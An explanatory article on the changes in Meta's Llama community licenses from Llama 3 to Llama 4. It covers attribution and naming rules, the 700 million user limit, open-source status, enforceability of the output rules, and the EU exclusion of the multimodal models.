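# How Meta's Llama licenses changed from Llama 3 to Llama 4

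## What did Meta's license allow and require when Llama 3 came out?

Llama is a family of large language models (AI systems that generate text) made by Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. The models are open-weight, so anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Users can then run the model on their own machines and alter it, whereas customers of a closed model can only send requests to the developer's servers.

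"Open-weight" means that people can get a model's weights, but the term doesn't specify what they may lawfully do with them. Meta sets those terms in a contract it calls a community license, and each version of Llama has its own. A developer accepts the license by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. Each license incorporates an acceptable use policy that lists prohibited uses, so breaching the policy also breaches the contract.

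Meta released five versions between April 2024 and April 2025. Llama 2, from the previous summer, is the baseline for the first of them.

- 18 July 2023: Llama 2, under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023).
- 18 April 2024: Llama 3, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, under the license that Meta (2024) called the *Meta Llama 3 Community License Agreement*.
- 23 July 2024: Llama 3.1, whose license Mitchell (2024), in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, set against the Llama 3 text line by line.
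- 25 September 2024: Llama 3.2, under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024).
- 6 December 2024: Llama 3.3, under Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024).
- 5 April 2025: Llama 4, under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025).

The Llama 4 heading gives an "effective date" where the earlier ones give a "release date". The difference doesn't matter because Meta released the Llama 4 models on the effective date, as Jaiswal (2025) reported for Reuters in *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*.

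### The Llama 3 license in order

In Section 1(a) of the Llama 3 license, Meta grants each licensee a "non-exclusive, worldwide, non-transferable and royalty-free limited license" to use, copy, distribute and modify the Llama Materials, meaning the weights, code and documentation. Meta does not limit this license to research, so a company can build Llama 3 into a product and charge for it.

Most of the duties in section 1(b) apply only when a licensee distributes something. Anyone who distributes the Llama Materials, a derivative model (one made by modifying Llama's weights) or a product that uses either must supply a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". Any distributed AI model created or improved with the Materials must have a name that begins with "Llama 3". Distributed copies of the Materials must include a text file with Meta's copyright notice. An insurer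 that runs Llama 3 in-house for its own staff distributes nothing, so on a plain reading it has none of these duties. But no licensee, even one that distributes nothing, may use Llama 3 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban three months later in Llama 3.1.

Section 1(b)(iv) brings in the acceptable use policy. On the download page for Llama 3, Meta sorts the prohibited uses under four headings, and licensees promise neither to engage in them nor to allow others to:

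- Breaking the law or violating other people's rights. The examples run from terrorism and child exploitation to malware, discrimination in hiring or lending, unlicensed practice of medicine or law, and collecting sensitive personal data without the consents that the law requires.
- Activities that risk death or bodily harm. These include military and nuclear applications, espionage, weapons, illegal drugs and controlled substances, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technologies or heavy machinery.
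- Deceiving people, through fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, fake reviews or impersonation, or by presenting the model's outputs as human work.
- Failing to tell end users about known dangers of an AI system.

Many of the policy's prohibitions repeat criminal law, but some cover work that is lawful almost everywhere. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage Burlington's grid. The policy forbids this, even if the government has certified the company as an infrastructure operator. The company may still use Llama for tasks unrelated to operating the grid. Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others whose plans are prohibited to write to it, and considers their requests case by case.

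The license refers to the policy by its web address, and the policy gives the same address for its most recent copy. Neither text makes clear whether a stricter policy posted later would bind someone who accepted the earlier one. Meta does edit the posted documents. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists a change to the Llama 3 license on 13 August 2026, though it affected only web addresses.

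Under sections 3 and 4, which are standard for software, Meta gives no warranty and accepts no liability for lost profits or indirect damages. Section 5 covers intellectual property. If a developer fine-tunes Llama 3 (trains it further on new data), the developer owns the modifications, as between the developer and Meta, and Meta still owns the original. The developer must still comply with section 1, including its display and naming requirements when distributing the fine-tuned model, because that model is a derivative of the Llama Materials.

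Section 5(c) ends the license of anyone who sues "Meta or any entity" on the ground that Llama 3 or its outputs infringe the plaintiff's intellectual property. For example, a newspaper that uses Llama 3 in its archive would lose its license on the day it sued Meta for copyright infringement, alleging that the model infringes the copyright in its articles, whether or not it later won. A counterclaim or a suit against another company that uses Llama would have the same result. Open-source licenses have milder versions of this clause. Under the widely used Apache 2.0 license, a patent suit over the software ends the plaintiff's patent license, but a copyright suit does not affect the plaintiff's rights. Section 5(c) also requires licensees to indemnify Meta, which means covering its costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model.

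Under section 6, Meta may terminate the agreement if the licensee breaches any term. The text does not require Meta to give a warning or a chance to fix the breach first. The licensee must then delete the Llama Materials and stop using them. California law governs the contract, and California's courts have exclusive jurisdiction, even for European licensees, who contract with Meta's Irish subsidiary.

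The Llama 2 license, released nine months earlier, already had most of these terms in nearly identical words: the grant, the copyright notice, the acceptable use policy, the ban on improving other language models, the user limit, the litigation clause and the termination clause. The terms that Llama 3 added all concerned credit and branding. They were the attribution rule ("Built with Meta Llama 3"), the naming rule, a duty to follow Meta's brand guidelines, and a narrow trademark license, which developers needed in order to put "Llama 3" in a model's name. Meta also extended the duty to provide a copy of the agreement from people who passed on the Materials or derivative works to anyone offering a product or service that used them.

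### The 700 million user limit

Under Section 2, very large companies must ask Meta for a separate license. This applies if the products of a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the version's release. Meta may refuse at its sole discretion, and the company has no rights under the contract until Meta agrees.

Whether a company needs Meta's permission to use a Llama version depends only on its user count in the month before that version's release. Suppose a messaging company had 650 million monthly users in March 2024, the month before Llama 3 came out, which put it under the limit and gave it the license. If it grew to 800 million by March 2025, it could keep using Llama 3 but would need permission for Llama 4, which came out on 5 April 2025. A company with 750 million users in March 2024 would need permission for Llama 3 even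 if it later lost half of them.

Many summaries miss that the limit of 700 million monthly active users applies only to companies that were already above it when a version was released. Belshaw, in *Llama 3 is only free to use until monthly active users exceed 700m*, treated it as a ceiling that a growing company might one day hit. A startup does not need to worry about that for any version already released.

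In its FAQ, Meta counts everyone who uses any product or service of the licensee or its affiliates, including software applications and hardware devices, not just users of Llama-based products. A phone maker with a billion active handsets would therefore be over the limit even if it wanted Llama 3 for a tool with a hundred users. Section 1(b)(ii) exempts those who receive Llama from another licensee as part of an integrated end-user product, so the same phone maker could buy finished office software with Llama inside without asking Meta. The license does not define "affiliates", which leaves some doubt about how the limit applies to a small licensee that a very large company buys after the release date.

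Meta has not changed the clause since Llama 2. The Llama 4 text is the same except for the version's name, and so is the Llama 3.1 text, which a reader quoted in full in the comments under Slashdot's *FSF* (2025). But each new version has a new release date, and therefore a new count.

### Is it open source?

Meta has long promoted Llama as open source. The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) quoted the company's staff introducing Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source LLM". According to a reader's comment on Slashdot, the Llama home page still offered "open-source AI models" in January 2025. DailyAI's *Open Source Initiative disagrees with Meta on ‘open’ AI* (2024) pointed out that the label can have commercial consequences and, because of laws such as the EU's AI Act, legal ones too.

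The usual test of whether a software license is open source is the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a California nonprofit. The relevant criteria here are the fifth, which bars discrimination against persons or groups, and the sixth, which bars discrimination against fields of endeavor, meaning kinds of use.

The Open Source Initiative applied both criteria to Llama 2's license within days of the model's release. *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* found that section 2 fails because it restricts commercial use for some users, and that the acceptable use policy fails because it prohibits certain purposes. It named controlled substances and critical infrastructure as prohibited fields where Llama might do a great deal of good. It also objected to requiring users to obey the law, because laws differ between countries and can be unjust.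 It disputed the claim that a license limiting use by competitors is open source, but not Meta's wish to set such a limit.

The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* reached the same verdict on the Llama 3.x series, finding that the newer licenses fail points 5 and 6 and deny users the freedom to run the model for any purpose. It also said that they exclude "any persons in the European Union" from using the model, which is an overstatement. The EU exclusion, which Llama 3 did not have, covers only multimodal models (those that handle images or other media as well as text), and people in the EU may still use products built on them. The rest of the verdict does not depend on this point, and both of the original grounds, the user limit and the prohibited uses, remain in Llama 4.

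The Free Software Foundation reached a similar result using its own test, the four freedoms set out in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* The first, "freedom 0", is the freedom to run a program as one wishes, for any purpose. In January 2025, as Slashdot reported, the Foundation ruled that the Llama 3.1 license is not a free software license and advised people not to use it. It found that the license denies users their freedom and purports to give Meta powers that belong to elected legislatures. It also objected that the license does not address the problems that machine learning raises for software freedom.

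Readers of that report argued about why Meta would want such a list. One defended it as legal cover, because a victim of harassment would sue Meta, which has money, and Meta could answer that it never authorized the use. Another replied that the duty to obey the law and the indemnity already serve that purpose. The reply is right about unlawful uses, at least where the user can afford to pay the indemnity. The policy's one distinct effect is then to forbid lawful uses, such as military work or running a power grid, which point 6 and freedom 0 protect.

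In October 2024 the Initiative also released a test for AI, the Open Source AI Definition. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. It also requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama fails the permission requirement for the reasons above, and the Initiative considers the new definition unnecessary for judging it.

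Llama would also fall short on the materials. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry records that Meta released code only for running the model and summarized the data as a mix of public, licensed and in-house material. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave Meta credit for naming its methods of acquiring that data, but a list of methods isn't nearly enough to rebuild the model. The Free Software Foundation would ask for even more. In slides from February 2025, its Zoe Kooyman argued that the training data itself should be free, so that users can retrain a model from scratch.

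Meta is more careful in its FAQ than in its marketing. The FAQ doesn't answer yes or no to the question "Are Llama models open source?" It describes "a bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse, while allowing broad commercial use and redistribution. The Llama 3 model card, Meta's technical summary of the model, also lists "a custom commercial license". Preventing misuse may be a good reason for the restrictions, but it doesn't make the license open source, because points 5 and 6 make no exception for restrictions with a good purpose. By the published definitions, Llama 3 was an open-weight model under a proprietary license, free of charge and open to commercial use by nearly every company in the world.

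## What changed in the rules on attribution, model names and outputs?

Meta rewrote these rules only once between Llama 3 and Llama 4, in the Llama 3.1 license of July 2024. The table compares the sections that contain the rules, 1(b) and 5(a), in all six licenses. "Materials" means the Llama Materials. Llama 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4 share a column because their wording differs only in version names and web addresses.

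| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the license | Goes with the Materials and derivative works | Also goes with products and services that *use* them | Also goes with products and services that *contain* them |
| Credit on display | No rule | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | "Built with Llama" |
| Start of a distributed model's name | No rule | "Llama 3", if the developer made or improved the model with the Materials | "Llama", if the developer made or improved the model with the Materials or their outputs |
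| Improving other large language models with the Materials or outputs | Banned, except for Llama 2 and its derivatives | Banned, except for Llama 3 and its derivatives | No ban |
| "Notice" file in copies of the Materials | Required | Required | Required |
| Trademark license | None | "Llama 3", only for obeying the naming rule | "Llama", only for obeying the naming rule |

Even without a trademark license, Meta let Llama 2 developers use its names in the ordinary course of describing and redistributing the Materials.

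### How the Llama 3 ban and naming rule fit together

Meta forbade licensees to use Llama 3 to improve any large language model other than Llama 3 and its derivative works. It also told them what to call AI models they improved with Llama 3, a rule that applied to the models the ban allowed. A developer could fine-tune Llama 3 on court judgments and distribute the result under a name such as "Llama 3 Legal". Because the ban covered only language models, a company could also use Llama 3 in training an image classifier and give the classifier a "Llama 3" name. Giving such a name to a language model from outside the Llama 3 family did not exempt it from the ban.

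The Llama 3 naming rule covered models that a developer made or improved with the Llama Materials, but it didn't mention outputs. Generating training data with Llama 3 arguably counts as using the Materials. But the license's ban on improving other large language models lists "any output or results" separately from the Materials, which suggests that Meta's drafters considered them different.

The license also leaves "derivative works" undefined. If a language model trained from scratch on Llama 3's outputs counted as a derivative work, the exception would cover it and the ban on using outputs would prohibit little. *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) records a common argument against that reading, which is that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) creates no derivative work because outputs aren't part of the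 original model. People usually make this argument to free the distiller from the license. Under Llama 3 it would have the opposite effect for anyone who had accepted the license, because a new model that isn't a derivative work falls outside the exception and under the ban.

In its FAQ, Meta describes the old ban more broadly than the license does. It says Llama 2 and Llama 3 users could not train "another AI model (LLM or otherwise)" on outputs, while the license uses only the term "large language model". Under the FAQ's wording, training the image classifier would have been a breach. The license incorporates the acceptable use policy but not the FAQ, so the license text is the better guide to what a licensee agreed to.

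### What Meta edited in Llama 3.1

Besides deleting the ban, Meta changed "Meta Llama" to "Llama" throughout the license, as Mitchell's comparison shows. Mitchell guessed that the company wanted the branding to suggest a community more than a vendor's project. Meta also removed the version number from the required words, so a name that begins with "Llama" no longer shows which version a model is based on, and therefore which license applies.

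Llama 3 already had a naming requirement, although *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes it as new in Llama 3.1. In Llama 3.1, Meta extended the requirement to models made using "any outputs or results of the Llama Materials". Because Meta also deleted the ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other language models, developers may train any model they like on those outputs, but if they distribute it they must name it after Llama.

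The attribution rule became narrower. Under Llama 3 it applied to any product or service that "uses" the Materials, and under Llama 3.1 to one that "contains" them. A travel site that sends its customers' questions to a Llama model on a cloud company's servers plainly uses Llama, but it is doubtful whether the site's service contains Llama, because the weights never leave the cloud company. The change may not help the travel site much, since Meta explains in its FAQ that the new rule covers anything "built on" Llama, which is close to the old wording.

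Meta used the same sentences in the Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3 licenses, and kept them word for word in the Llama 4 license.

### Three cases

**A chatbot on a fine-tuned Llama.** A bank fine-tunes Llama on its own documents and offers its customers a chatbot that runs on the resulting model. Llama 3's ban on improving other large language models doesn't apply, because the fine-tuned model is a derivative work. Under the Llama 3 license, the bank has to display "Built with Meta Llama 3" and provide a copy of the license. Under the Llama 3.1 through Llama 4 licenses, it still has to provide the license, but the display reads "Built with Llama".

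The license lets the bank put the display on a website, user interface, blog post or about page, or in product documentation, but it must be prominent. According to Meta's FAQ, a credit is prominent enough in the first few sentences about the tool on an about page, or in the title, subtitle or opening sentences of a blog post. A credit in a footnote or on the last page of a four-page article is not. The bank can link to the license instead of including a copy.

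The naming rule covers the AI model, not the product, so the bank can call its chatbot anything. The rule is less clear about whether the model itself needs a Llama name if it never leaves the bank's servers. The license requires one for a model that a developer has "distributed or made available", and letting customers chat with a model arguably makes it available to them. The FAQ mentions only distribution, and its examples of finished products include the credit and the license copy but not the name. A cautious bank would give the model a Llama name anyway, since this takes little effort.

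A startup might have Llama write a million questions and answers, then train its own language model on them from scratch. The Llama 3 license bans this, even if the startup gives the model a "Llama 3" name or keeps it private. The licenses for Llama 3.1 to 4 let the startup train and sell the model, but its name must begin with "Llama". Meta's FAQ says the model doesn't need the words "Built with Llama", because it might not incorporate any part of Llama. The startup also doesn't have to supply the Llama license with the model, because that requirement applies to the Llama Materials.

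The rule sets no minimum amount of Llama output. If one dataset in a hundred came from Llama, the startup has still used "any outputs" to improve its model and must include "Llama" in the model's name. Under section 5(a), all goodwill from the use of "Llama" belongs to Meta, so the startup is building a brand it doesn't own. That section also gives the startup its right to use the name, and it doesn't survive termination of the license. If Meta ended the agreement over some other breach, the startup might have to rename its model.

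No version of the license requires a licensee that distributes nothing to credit Llama or give its model a special name. This includes a hospital that fine-tunes Llama for its own staff. If the hospital then trains a different internal language model on Llama's outputs, it breaks the Llama 3 license but not the later ones. Sharing its model with an affiliated clinic could cause problems, because the license doesn't define "made available" and a clinic that is a separate legal entity may count as an outsider.

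### Do developers comply?

Anyone can check whether a fine-tuned model's name follows the naming rule. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a version of Llama 3.1, does, and so does Abacus.AI's Llama-3-Smaug-8B. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025), which sorted 1,018 models into families, found that the Smaug model was wrongly tagged with Llama 2's license and reclassified it by hand.

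The best-known models that break the rule come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which it made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 on text from its own R1 model. The rule applies because DeepSeek modified Llama's weights. Both names include "Llama" but start with "DeepSeek". They break the rule's wording but hardly its purpose, since they still show that the models are based on Llama.

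Compliance with the attribution rule seems to be worse. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, wrote that "almost no one complies" with display rules of this kind, including Llama's. Lambert follows open-weight models closely, but this is a judgment, not a count. Some companies do comply. CrowdStrike, a security company, puts "Built with Llama" above the full Llama 3.1 license on the *Legal Notices* page of its product documentation. The license permits the credit in product documentation, but few customers are likely to read a page of legal notices, and a credit that appeared only there might not be prominent by the standard of Meta's FAQ.

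The large studies of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, measured license labels, not names or credits. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covered about 2 million models and examined how licenses change as developers build one model on another. The labels tend to drift from restrictive licenses to permissive ones. The study's ordering of licenses accounts for 94% of the directions of drift, and Llama, Gemma (Google's open-weight family) and OpenRAIL licenses took seven of the first eight places. Developers who start from such models therefore often publish their versions under labels such as Apache 2.0, which has none of the original restrictions.

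More license terms disappear when developers build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licenses across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers removed restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licenses written specifically for machine learning survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, while permissive licenses survived the whole chain from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Neither study reports a separate figure for Llama.

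A changed license label is only indirect evidence of a breach. From Llama 3.1 on, the license requires a separate model trained on Llama's outputs to have "Llama" in its name, but it doesn't set that model's license terms. A model called "Llama Heron" could therefore fully comply under Apache 2.0. RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026), a scan of about 2.9 million models, says that nobody may put an Apache license on a model "trained using Llama", because developers can't pass on rights they don't have. That is right for a fine-tuned Llama, which still contains Meta's weights, but too broad for a separate model trained on the outputs of these later versions.

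For those separate models, outsiders often can't check compliance. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in their metadata. If a developer trains a model on Llama's outputs and chooses another name, the published files may contain no sign of it. Chestek (2025), a lawyer commenting on a proposed license for AI models in *Please review revised ModelGo licenses*, raised a similar problem with "copyleft" terms, which require derived works to carry the same license. She doubted that such terms can work where developers train new models by distillation or on synthetic data, and warned that they could become unmanageable. The naming rule requires less than copyleft, but someone still has to track where the data came from.

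### Can Meta enforce the rules on outputs?

Suppose a university generates a dataset with Llama 3.1 and publishes it. A company that has never used Llama trains a language model on the dataset and sells the model as "Heron". The naming rule would require the company to call it "Llama Heron" instead.

The company is probably free to ignore the rule, because it never agreed to it. Using the dataset doesn't count as acceptance, because the license's definition of Llama Materials doesn't include outputs. Section 1(b) also doesn't require the university to attach the license to its dataset. Henderson and Lemley reach the same result from general contract law, arguing that terms of use bind the people who deal with the AI company and don't "run with" the output. The Llama 3 ban had the same gap, since a licensee could publish outputs and someone who had never accepted the license could train on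 them.

Copyright applies even to people who never agreed to a license, but Meta probably has no copyright in Llama's outputs. The US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produces without creative input from a human author. Henderson and Lemley point out that if the outputs have an author, it is more likely the user than the company that made the model. They also doubt that copyright protects the model's weights, which the license describes as Meta's property. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights, and copyright excludes purely functional material.

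Meta has a better argument against a company that has accepted the license for some other reason. The naming rule covers "any outputs", not just those that the licensee generated. A lab that downloaded Llama 3.1 last year to test it is a party to the contract. As worded, the rule applies to that lab even if it trains on Llama 3.1 outputs from a dataset it later finds online. Many companies that train language models have presumably tried Llama, so the rule binds more of them than it first appears to. But each license covers only its own model's outputs.

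Duan and colleagues reject the view that people who never signed a license can disregard it. Their argument is mainly practical. They say that violations spread to downstream models, and that developers struggle to fix them later because they don't know what their models depend on. That gives companies good reason to check their data, but it doesn't explain how a contract could bind someone who never entered it.

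Even against a developer who clicked "I Accept", Meta could lose on preemption, the doctrine that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright by another name. Henderson and Lemley include required naming schemes among the terms at risk. US courts disagree about how far the doctrine reaches into contracts:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple two-party contract isn't equivalent to copyright, and enforced a license that the buyer had never signed. Many courts follow it.
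- In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit threw out a lyrics site's claim that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. The site didn't own the lyrics, and the court treated the claim as an attempt to control copying.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected the social network's contract claims over the scraping of public posts, saying that X was trying to set up a private copyright system.

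The Llama license sends disputes to California's courts, so the last case is the most relevant. The law there is unsettled, and Henderson and Lemley say only that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, has "perhaps" turned away from *ProCD*. They add that a promise to pay helps a contract survive preemption, but Llama users make no such promise because the model is free.

Meta could answer that Genius and X wanted to keep others from taking material, whereas a Llama licensee may copy the outputs, train on them and sell the result, provided it uses the right name. That distinction is fair, and it makes the naming rule easier to defend than the ban it replaced. Henderson and Lemley expected terms that restrict competition to do worst in court, because antitrust law and the doctrine of copyright misuse also count against them. So the output rule that Meta gave up in July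 2024 was the one it was least likely to be able to enforce.

No court seems to have ruled on either requirement. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sought damages or an injunction over terms like these, though some had suspended users' accounts. Suspending an account does little to stop someone who already has the weights. Since the Llama 2 policy, Meta has invited people to report unlicensed uses of Llama. It can terminate the license of a developer who leaves out the name or the credit, but there is no known case where it has. In October 2026, Lambert called the license for Meta's newer Muse Spark Open model unproven in court and expected Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

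## Why can EU developers not license the multimodal models?

Meta released its first multimodal Llama models in September 2024, as part of Llama 3.2, and refused to license them to developers based in the European Union. Meta blamed uncertainty over how regulators would apply EU data protection law, while some commentators blamed the AI Act. The evidence fits Meta's explanation better, but that explanation doesn't account for why the exclusion is still in force.

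### Where the exclusion is and whom it covers

Meta excludes EU developers from the Llama 3.2 multimodal models in the acceptable use policy, which appears below the main license on the download page, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*. Section 1(a) of the license grants a "worldwide" license with no exception for the EU, so someone who reads only the main license will miss the exclusion. A paragraph after the policy's list of prohibited uses provides that, for multimodal models, the rights in section 1(a) "are not being granted" to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Because the policy is part of the contract, this paragraph has the same force as if it were in section 1(a). Meta repeated it for Llama 3.3 and in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), changing only the version number.

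The exclusion denies EU developers a license for the multimodal models, whereas the prohibited uses around it, such as running a power grid with Llama, breach a license the user already has. A Danish company that downloads a multimodal Llama model therefore may not use, copy, modify or distribute it for any purpose, including research.

The exclusion depends on where the developer is based, not where it uses the model. It covers only the EU, although Meta's Irish subsidiary is the contracting party for the whole European Economic Area and Switzerland, so a Norwegian or Swiss company can license the models but a Swedish one can't. It is unclear whether public universities and government agencies in the EU are excluded, because the exclusion mentions only individuals and companies.

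The restriction does not apply to end users of a product or service that incorporates the models. For example, an architect in Lisbon may use American design software that includes Llama 4. The policy doesn't define "end user", so it is less clear whether the exemption covers a Lisbon startup that accesses Llama 4 through an American cloud service and builds its own product with it.

### Meta's four cases

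In its FAQ, Meta explains how the exclusion applies to people and companies with ties on both sides of the border:

- **An EU resident with a non-EU employer.** A programmer who lives in Spain and works directly for a Canadian company may use the models in her job, because the license belongs to the company. She may not use them for her own projects.
- **A non-EU company selling into the EU.** A Korean company may sell a product that contains the models in the EU, and its customers there may use it.
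- **A non-EU affiliate of an EU company.** The Brazilian subsidiary of a French group may build and distribute products with the models, but no EU affiliate may take part in that work.
- **An EU office of a non-EU company.** An American company may have the developers in its Berlin office work with the models.

The last two answers can conflict because many companies run their foreign offices through local subsidiaries. If the Berlin office is a German subsidiary, it is an EU-based affiliate and is excluded under Meta's third answer, even though its developers would do the same work as the developers described in the fourth.

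The download barrier on Hugging Face depends on the user's location, which is not the test in the contract. When Llama 3.2 came out, Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quoted a notice on the multimodal models' pages that nobody could download them from the EU. Such a barrier stops the American company's Berlin developers, who have a license, but lets through a French developer visiting London, who doesn't.

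### Why the same words excluded more in Llama 4

Llama 3.2 included two multimodal models, with 11 and 90 billion parameters, and two smaller text-only models, with 1 and 3 billion. Durner found that the text-only models were available in the EU as usual.

Llama 3.3 consisted of a single text-only model, so the paragraph did not restrict it. In the Hugging Face discussion *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, the user ptrdvn asked whether the paragraph applied to Llama 3.3, and a member of Meta's Llama team replied that it covered only multimodal models.

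With Llama 4, Meta stopped offering a text-only alternative. Both released models, Scout and Maverick, process text and images in one shared architecture, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold*. The exclusion applies to multimodal models regardless of how a developer uses them, so an EU company that only wants to summarize contracts can't license Llama 4. The newest Llama version open to EU developers is Llama 3.3.

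### The dispute over Europeans' posts

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users across the EU. The regulator identified problems with the plan, according to its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). Meta announced the plan in May and, by its own count, sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications offering a way to opt out.

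The privacy group noyb objected that Meta wasn't asking for consent. It called on authorities in eleven European countries to act, according to The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024). Meta paused the training on 14 June. Some reports called this an order, but Meta said the regulator had requested it, and the Data Protection Commission welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause" in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024).

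A month later, Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal model from the EU. Its statement in Axios' *Scoop* (2024) cited "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" but named no law. Axios reported that Meta's problem was with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, not the AI Act. AFP, in a report carried by Space War, attributed the GDPR explanation to Meta. A Meta representative told Axios that European regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret existing law, and that Meta needed European data for its products to reflect the region's terminology and culture.

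European Commission spokesman Regnier replied that companies are responsible for making their services comply with EU law, as quoted in Engadget's *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty*.

In September 2024, Meta, Ericsson, Spotify and other companies published an open letter criticizing the EU's "inconsistent regulatory decision making" on AI. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* noted that the letter focused on open-source and multimodal models, both priorities of Meta. That same month, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, for a formal opinion. Meta released Llama 3.2, with the EU exclusion, on 25 September.

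The board's opinion, issued in December, set out general criteria for judging when training on personal data is lawful. Meta then revised its plan to give users clearer notices, more time and an easier objection form, and added measures to filter and de-identify the data. After reviewing the changes, the Irish regulator let the plan proceed, with training due to begin on 27 May 2025. Meta had released Llama 4, again with the exclusion, seven weeks before that date.

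### Data protection or the AI Act?

Commentators outside Meta have often named the AI Act as the reason. IO+, for example, wrote in *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* that the Llama 4 exclusion "seems to be motivated by" the Act's transparency and compliance requirements. That is an inference, and two facts count against it.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models (those that can perform many tasks and that developers build into many products) began to apply only in August 2025, after Meta had released every Llama version through Llama 4. This timing suggests that the Act may not explain the restriction, but companies do prepare for laws in advance.

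Meta withheld its multimodal models, but the EU AI Act's duties don't depend on whether a model handles images. They are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations (floating-point operations). The largest Llama 3.1 model, which is text-only, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Meta released it in the EU six days after announcing that it would hold back multimodal models.

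The Llama 4 models probably fall below the threshold. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the parameters active for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Scout and Maverick each have 17 billion active parameters, and Stanford CRFM's report on Meta gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. That comes to roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for Scout and 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Maverick, not counting the larger model that Meta used as a teacher. If the Act had been Meta's main worry, Meta would have had more reason to withhold the big text-only model.

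The evidence that data protection led to the restriction is Meta's own account, the pause a month before the announcement, and a wider pattern of delayed and withheld releases. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic up to May 2026. It tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection was the main barrier, especially for training on personal data, and models for images, audio and video seemed to face more obstacles than text models. The report found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. But the report relied on public sources, including the companies' own explanations, so its findings are only partly independent of Meta's account.

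Meta's plan to release the same model in the UK fits both explanations. The UK has nearly the same data protection law as the EU, which suggests that the problem was how EU regulators applied that law. But the UK also has no AI Act, so the Act could have been the problem instead.

Data protection law also doesn't fully explain the exclusion. The GDPR protects personal data in text as well as in pictures, and refusing a license to a French company doesn't remove anyone's data from the model. Nor does it keep the model out of the EU, because Meta lets foreign companies sell products there that contain it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, has reported that many European policymakers suspect American companies of holding back products to make a political point. Meta was lobbying for clearer rules when it introduced the exclusion and may have intended it partly to put pressure on regulators, but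 no document shows this.

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the AI Act's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Meta had written the exclusion ten months earlier, so the refusal is weak evidence of its original motive.

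### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The AI Act has lighter rules for open-source models. Article 53 of the Act gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties, which Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, summarize:

- keep technical documentation of the model;
- give developers who build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a copyright policy that respects opt-outs from data mining;
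- publish a summary of the training data.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source license has only the last two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. To qualify, the provider must also publish the weights, architecture and information on usage, and not monetize the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

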